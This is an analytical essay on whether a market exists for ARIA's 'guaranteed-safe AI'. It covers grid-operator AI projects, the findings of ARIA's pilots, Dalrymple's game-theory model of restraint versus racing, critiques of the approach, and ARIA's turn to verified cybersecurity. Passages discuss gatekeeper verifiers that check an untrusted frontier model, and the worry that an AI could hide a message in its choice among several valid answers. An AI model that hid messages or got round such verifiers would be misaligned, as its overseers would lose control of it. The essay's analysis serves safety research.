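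Grid operators have taken a similar route. In 2025, California's operator announced a pilot of generative AI that reads power-plant outage reports. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the grid in ARIA's favourite example, is developing AI for its control room. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes projects that include a dispatch optimiser built with Alphabet's Tapestry and a scheduling adviser built with the British company Faculty AI. NESO's *Volta* puts spending on the adviser at £1 million between May 2025 and February 2026, more than the average of £600,000 per team that ARIA budgeted for its first-phase pilots. NESO funds the work through an innovation allowance that consumers ultimately pay for, so it was not an ordinary commercial purchase either.

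NESO does want assurance, and it has a separate verification and validation project with the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes the consultancy's earlier work on explainable AI for deciding how much spare generating capacity to hold in reserve. The roadmap in NESO's *Volta programme* includes control-room "shadowing", in which new software runs beside the existing process before anyone relies on it. Verification in such projects can include proof but often means systematic checking. So far NESO appears to be relying on explanations, outside review and parallel trials.

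### What ARIA's pilots found

ARIA's nine pilots offered a direct test of demand, because ARIA had asked the teams to find out what customers needed. Six of them show the range:

| Team | Application |
|---|---|
| HASH, a software start-up | biopharmaceutical supply chains |
| University of Oxford (SAGEflex) | electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the grid |
| University of Oxford | automated business processes |
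| Mind Foundry and WSP | maintenance of bridges and other structures |
| Lindus Health and University of Oxford | design of clinical trials |
| University of York | automated driving |

HASH did the most extensive customer research. For *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, it held more than 100 interviews in 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH sells software for this kind of work and so had a reason to find demand, which makes its less welcome findings more credible.

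The interviewees agreed about their problems but not about AI. A few companies wanted supply chains that would detect and respond to disruptions with little human involvement. Others were using AI to draft meeting minutes. Many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term and preferred to check, approve and change what the AI proposed. The most consistent obstacle to a pilot was access to usable data, which may be stored on a single factory machine or belong to a supplier who will not share it. Experienced planners also held much of the knowledge needed for a world model but had never written down why they made particular decisions. A proof would not remove either obstacle, and the company would have to overcome both before it could build the world model.

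Users who could not trace or explain an AI system's recommendations often repeated the analysis by hand, even when the system had a low error rate. This finding does support the advocates, because an assurance that users trusted would save them that work. But users also wanted to see the reasoning and edit the result, and a proof certificate does not automatically let them do either. If a planner changes a delivery plan, the verifier has to check the new plan before the guarantee covers it.

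HASH's route to deployment has six stages. In the first four, a company combines its data, documents its decisions, adds monitoring, and then adds predictions. In the fifth, the AI recommends actions for people to approve, and in the sixth it acts by itself. The safety guarantee becomes important only in the last two stages, and HASH says each earlier stage is valuable on its own. A customer could therefore pay for better data and forecasts without ever buying a guarantee.

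HASH's example of refrigerated medicines shows how this could happen. A system would predict when a shipment was about to get too warm and switch it to a cooler route. The specification would forbid any action that made overheating more likely and any delivery of medicine that had failed its temperature check. HASH cites an estimate that overheating and similar failures cost the industry more than $35 billion a year worldwide. But a company could avoid part of that loss with a good prediction and a dispatcher who acts on it, and companies already buy such predictions. Air Cargo Week's *AI usage moves from pilot to pillar, claims LogiPharma in new report* says that AI adoption was strongest in prediction in a 2025 survey of 100 senior supply-chain leaders. A conference organiser ran the survey, which probably attracted keen adopters.

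HASH offered its platform free to pilot partners and planned trials with multinational firms for 2026. In May 2026 it said it was working with companies to develop and deploy systems, and was looking for more partners in other industries to test the technology. A company that accepts free software and gives staff time to it shows some interest, but a paid order would be much stronger evidence of demand.

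Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure* argues that without assurance of safety, AI products for bridges and similar structures will struggle to reach production or will fail entirely. It also advertises Windward Inspect, an AI tool for bridge inspection already used by the company's pilot partner, the engineering firm WSP. WSP reported cost savings of 48 per cent over the life of a structure. WSP did not wait for a safety guarantee before using this tool. That is compatible with the paper's argument, because the existing tool collects and compares images for engineers, while the proposed one would help decide which repairs come first.

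Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials, was in a similar position. Lindus Health (2025) says that clinical researchers have been reluctant to adopt AI tools and that proofs would help build trust. The company already had AI that predicts trial outcomes and drafts trial protocols. Its ARIA project would recommend good practice to researchers, so a person would still make the decision.

The SAGEflex team planned to produce test problems, a software platform and a list of what grid applications need from a gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two 2026 papers as the key results, one on coordinating large numbers of household devices and one on data centres that adjust their power use to steady the grid. This is useful research, but it does not show whether a grid company would buy the result. According to the University of Oxford, the business-process team planned to evaluate automated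 systems with PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of different outcomes in a model. The team's potential customers include many offices that need no safety certificate. York's project set out to connect theoretical safety methods with the car industry's existing practice, according to the University of York's *Safeguarded AI programme funding*.

None of these six teams appears to have named a customer that committed money to a guarantee. This weakens the commercial argument but doesn't refute it, because the pilots were short, the teams had no finished gatekeeper to sell, and they never reached the product phase, which was cancelled.

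### How to tell unmet demand from absent demand

Advocates can reply that they would expect low sales. If buyers cannot trust AI to act alone, they will use it as an adviser or put it behind a conventional safety layer, and these are the products on sale. The radiologist, the hurricane forecaster and the NESO control room all use AI in one of these two ways. The value advocates hope for would come from letting AI act without waiting for a person, but nobody yet sells a proven system that does this.

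This is a fair point about grids and medicine supply, where AI mostly still advises, but it is weaker where AI already acts alone. Waymo's cars and IDx-DR reached customers without a proof of the whole system. Google has let AI control the cooling of some of its data centres since 2018, with software that checks each action against safety limits the operators set. This resembles a gatekeeper without the mathematical guarantee. If simple limits and a tested backup are enough for most customers, few will pay extra for a proof.

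Conditional orders would help show whether there is unmet demand for guaranteed-safe AI. For example, the operator of the hypothetical island could agree to buy an AI dispatcher at a fixed price if a verifier shows that the daily probability of harm is below 10⁻⁴. A buyer who wants such a product can sign the contract before the product exists. If vendors offer such contracts on reasonable terms and operators in several sectors turn them down, the demand is probably absent or too small to matter.

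The SAGEflex team could also look for grid companies that tried a learned controller, were satisfied with its performance and data, and rejected it only because it had no guarantee. The team would then need to ask whether a year of shadow running or a conventional safety layer would have changed their minds. If so, the companies wanted reassurance, but not necessarily proof.

Once a working product exists, a vendor could offer the same controller with and without a proof certificate, at different prices. If the regulator treated both versions alike, the extra amount customers were willing to pay would measure what the proof is worth to them. If the regulator accepted the proof in place of some tests, part of that amount would reflect the savings on testing. The advocates' case would be strongest if customers paid more for the certificate and then let the AI act where they had previously insisted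 on human approval.

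## Whether a market for proven systems can keep pace with frontier AI

Customers who pay for proof can sustain a small industry without changing how others build software. Railway customers have bought tools for the B method since the 1990s, yet most software still ships without a proof. But the fourth link in the commercial argument requires sales of guaranteed-safe AI to sustain products that can compete with AI that has no guarantee, even as general-purpose models improve every few months.

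### How large the market would have to be

In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple hoped that the main companies and states in AI would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. He thought such an agreement could hold if guaranteed systems yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, and if the defences took less than 15 years to build.

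An appendix to the thesis models the choice as a game between two players. Each player either restricts itself to guaranteed-safe AI or races ahead with mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1, and an accident leaves both players with 0. The other assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50 per cent, and guaranteed-safe AI with probability 0.6 per cent.
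- A restrained player beats a racing rival only 5 per cent of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.
- A player who loses to a mainstream winner gets 10 per cent of what the winner gets. A player who loses to a restrained winner gets at least 99 per cent, because the winner would share the benefits.
- Guaranteed-safe AI yields a fraction α₀ of mainstream AI's returns for T years, and the full returns after that.

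Dalrymple discounts future returns at 5.33 per cent a year, so γ = 1/1.0533. The share of mainstream AI's total value that guaranteed-safe AI retains is then:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

For a successful programme he assumed T = 10 years and α₀ of about 17 per cent, which makes α about 0.66. The expected payoffs to a player are:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player shows restraint | 0.66 | 0.08 |
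| Player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The player does better by matching its rival, whether the rival shows restraint or races, so either an agreement or a race can persist. With these payoffs, a player should show restraint only if it is at least 57 per cent confident that its rival will, and sales to grid operators would not provide that confidence.

An agreement can hold in this model when α is above about 0.505. A 5 per cent share meets that condition for up to 14 years, but a share of zero meets it for up to 13. Meeting it for the full 15 years requires a share of nearly 9 per cent. On Dalrymple's assumptions, the 5 per cent share therefore adds about one year, and a ten-year programme would need no commercial returns.

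The assumed 50 per cent chance of an accident matters far more. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident estimate, without using evidence about accidents. If the players think an accident is less likely, the share they need from guaranteed-safe AI rises steeply:

| Years of restraint | Accident risk 50% | Accident risk 25% | Accident risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 40% | 78% |
| 15 | 9% | 55% | 83% |
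| 20 | 23% | 63% | 86% |

A niche in regulated industry could plausibly satisfy players who already fear a catastrophe, but it would do little to persuade those who don't.

The appendix contains no market data for the 17 per cent and no estimate of what regulated sectors would contribute, so it provides no evidence that they could reach even 5 per cent. In the revised thesis, Ammann looks for applications that would each bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature. If unconstrained AI were worth £1 trillion a year, 5 per cent would be £50 billion, or a hundred applications worth £500 million each. The niche would need even more applications than that, because the £500 million includes benefits to the public that no vendor could collect.

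### Whether narrow products can compete

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, called using AI to write verified software "uncompetitive" as a replacement for generally capable AI. He was speaking only for himself, and said he likes formal verification and broadly supports this use of AI. But he does not expect explicit software to "outperform machine learning at the things machine learning is best at". He thinks people should use explicit software where it performs better, but somebody will still have to deal with the risks of the AI that does the remaining work.

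He also argued that restricting AI to the role of a tool is unstable. With very little programming, a customer can turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it express the answer as commands for a robot, and running these steps in a loop. A vendor of a proven dispatcher would therefore compete with other dispatchers and with any general-purpose model that an operator's engineers can connect to the controls.

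*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replied to this talk and to other criticisms. Ammann agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can usefully prove things about the weights of a large model, but said that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't depend on doing so. The large model can remain untrusted as long as a verifier checks its output against the world model. This weakens the objection considerably, because the guaranteed product can contain a frontier model. When a better model comes out, the vendor can swap it in and keep the same verifier.

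The vendor would still lose any capability the verifier cannot check. On the hypothetical island, a frontier model might propose a new battery schedule and also offer to negotiate with the fish-processing plant about moving its night shift. The verifier can check the schedule against the grid's equations, but it has no equations for the negotiation. An operator who insists on a guarantee would therefore have to forgo the negotiation. As frontier models get better at open-ended work, operators who don't require a guarantee may gain a larger advantage.

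For AI that might manipulate people, Ammann suggested proving that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, so that the AI cannot hide a message in its choice among several. Some scheduling problems have a single best answer, but a legal brief or a bridge design does not. A commenter on her post asked, if the plan was to limit such AI to tasks with only one correct answer, "what fraction of economically valuable work this corresponds to". Ammann allows a looser version that only limits how much information the choice can carry, which would admit more tasks. She gives no fraction in the post, but she writes that the approach suits power grids, supply chains and the management of research, though not chatbots, and that there are more suitable domains than one might think.

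Her main answer to the charge of narrowness is that one workflow can produce many narrow products, which together might cover a lot. This depends on how much of the work carries over from one product to the next, a question that is also central to Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that specifications and verification methods are reusable.

Suppose a world model and specification cost F to build, testing each new version of the AI costs t, and verifying it costs c. Proof becomes cheaper than testing after F/(t − c) versions. If F is £5 million, t is £500,000 and c is £50,000, that takes 12 versions. Rapid progress in frontier AI can help the vendor recover F sooner, because a vendor who updates every four months reaches the twelfth version in four years, while one who updates annually takes 12 years. But the vendor pays much of F again for each new kind of product, and still pays for all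 the testing where the regulator gives no certification credit for the proof.

By the same sum, cheaper proofs alone would not help much. Cutting c by 90 per cent, to £5,000, lowers the break-even point only from 12 versions to 11, while halving F lowers it to six. Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann quotes, makes the related point that many of the greatest difficulties come before the proof, in modelling and specification. He adds that if overcoming them requires a superintelligent AI, the help would come too late.

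Ammann expects AI well below that level to help experts write world models, much as it already helps programmers, with people auditing the result. This is plausible where the science is already in textbooks, as it is for power flow, but less plausible for the supply chains HASH studied, where much of the necessary knowledge and data was inaccessible.

Another commenter, who had attended the workshop where the team drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Somebody replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test the approach.

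### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for its safeguarded workflow, and had paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition for this funding, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and measurements by the evaluator METR were consistent with this. He already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to its open-source tools for modelling and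 proof.

ARIA later cancelled the second phase of applications to cyber-physical systems, which might have produced the demonstration that critics wanted. The reason given on its programme page was that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ARIA also described cybersecurity as the area where the need for guaranteed tools was "both most acute and most time-sensitive".

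The most capable models are on general sale, so a safeguarded product has to win customers on its merits. If governments or developers had kept those models off the open market, a safeguarded product might have been the only way for many customers to use them.

The revised thesis adds that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The 5 per cent condition was part of the case for that consensus, so it matters much less to the new plan.

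None of these statements mentions weak demand from regulated industries, but that omission is not evidence of strong demand. ARIA said in its 2024 call for proposals that it would decide on the second phase in early 2026 based on the pilots' results, but the reasons it later published concern frontier AI, not those results. The cancellation is therefore little evidence of whether grid operators or hospitals would buy guaranteed-safe AI. It does lend some support to critics who say that specialised systems struggle to keep pace, since ARIA decided that specialised machine learning was a poor investment when general-purpose models were improving so quickly.

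ARIA has not ruled out physical systems. The revised thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme is due to end.

### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In 2024 it had left out verified software because it was already considered possible and valuable. In its cybersecurity call of May 2026, ARIA attributes its new interest mainly to the growing threat. AI models had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ARIA argues that if code is proven to behave only as specified, attackers who work purely through code have nothing left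 to find. It excludes phishing, misconfiguration and physical attacks from that claim.

Proof at this scale used to take too much work. The call reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing code. The revised thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, proving that toolkit correct would take about 46 person-years. Kernels are unusually hard to verify, so the true figure would probably be lower, but proving the toolkit correct would still take far longer than writing it.

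ARIA wants its teams to use AI to close this gap. The call asked for small teams, typically of two to four people, working in eight-week sprints, with a separate "red team" trying to break each result. It expected budgets of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with up to £200,000 of computing per sprint. Over a 15-month project, computing could cost as much as £1.6 million, or about half of the budget, whereas almost all the cost of proof used to be the time of scarce specialists.

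In the call, ARIA also claims that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. It starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost about £5 trillion in 2020, and attributes 30 to 40 per cent of such losses to attacks through code alone. The £1 trillion is an estimate of how much the world would benefit from ending a whole class of attack, not a forecast of sales. A firm that sold verified firewalls would capture a tiny part of it.

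Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proof affordable, and perhaps that people will buy it. That success would be much weaker evidence of a market for guaranteed-safe control of physical systems. ARIA itself pointed out in 2024 that verified software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, because the world model is implicit in the logic of the specification. Verifying software therefore largely avoids the hardest part of guaranteeing an AI dispatcher or an insulin pump, which is showing that the model matches the physical world. Most buyers of secure software also face no certification requirements comparable to an airliner's, so their purchases would not test whether certification creates demand.

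### Who gains when proofs become cheap

AI systems had become fairly good at writing verified code by the time ARIA issued its call. Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a verified form of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a more general proof language. Today's models are much stronger. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how an AI agent had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The agent used Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in theorem proving.

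In both cases the goal was easy to state precisely. Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications, and "decompression undoes compression" is a one-line specification. Nobody can specify in one line what a safe ventilator does for every patient. The results therefore show that c, the cost of verifying a new version, is falling fast, but they are weaker evidence about F, the cost of the world model and specification.

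They also suggest that specialist vendors will struggle to keep an advantage in writing proofs. If a customer's general-purpose model can write the proof and a free program can check it, the customer has little reason to pay a vendor to write it. ARIA is encouraging this outcome. Dalrymple said that it would release its tools as open source so that frontier developers could use them to train models in formal reasoning. General-purpose AI that routinely proves its work would be a great success for people mainly concerned with safety, but a serious problem for start-ups that hoped to sell proofs.

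Investors nevertheless see a business in AI that produces checkable proofs. Harmonic, whose Aristotle system writes proofs in Lean, raised $100 million in July 2025 and another $120 million that November, at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Axiom, another AI mathematics start-up, raised $64 million in 2025. Both present mathematics as a route to AI that customers can trust in other fields. The funding reflects investors' hopes rather than sales to regulated customers, and neither company began with a certified controller for a physical system.

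Amazon has added formal checks to Bedrock, its general-purpose AI platform. Since August 2025, customers have been able to turn a written policy, such as the rules for employee leave, into formal logic and check a model's answers against it. Amazon claims "up to 99%" accuracy for these checks. A strict proof would have no error rate, but the service can make mistakes when it translates ordinary language into logic. By including such checks in a platform customers already use, a large supplier could take much of the market for proof.

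Frontier AI may take longer to absorb regulated products. An aircraft maker needs a supplier that will keep one version of a system fixed for years, document how it was built, answer the regulator's questions and accept liability if it fails. Frontier developers replace their models every few months and may not want that work. A specialist could buy access to a frontier model, use it to write the world model and the proof, and sell a small, fixed controller with a certificate. The specialist could trail the frontier in general ability if its controller were better than its rivals' in that one market and customers or regulators valued the certificate enough to cover the cost of the world model.
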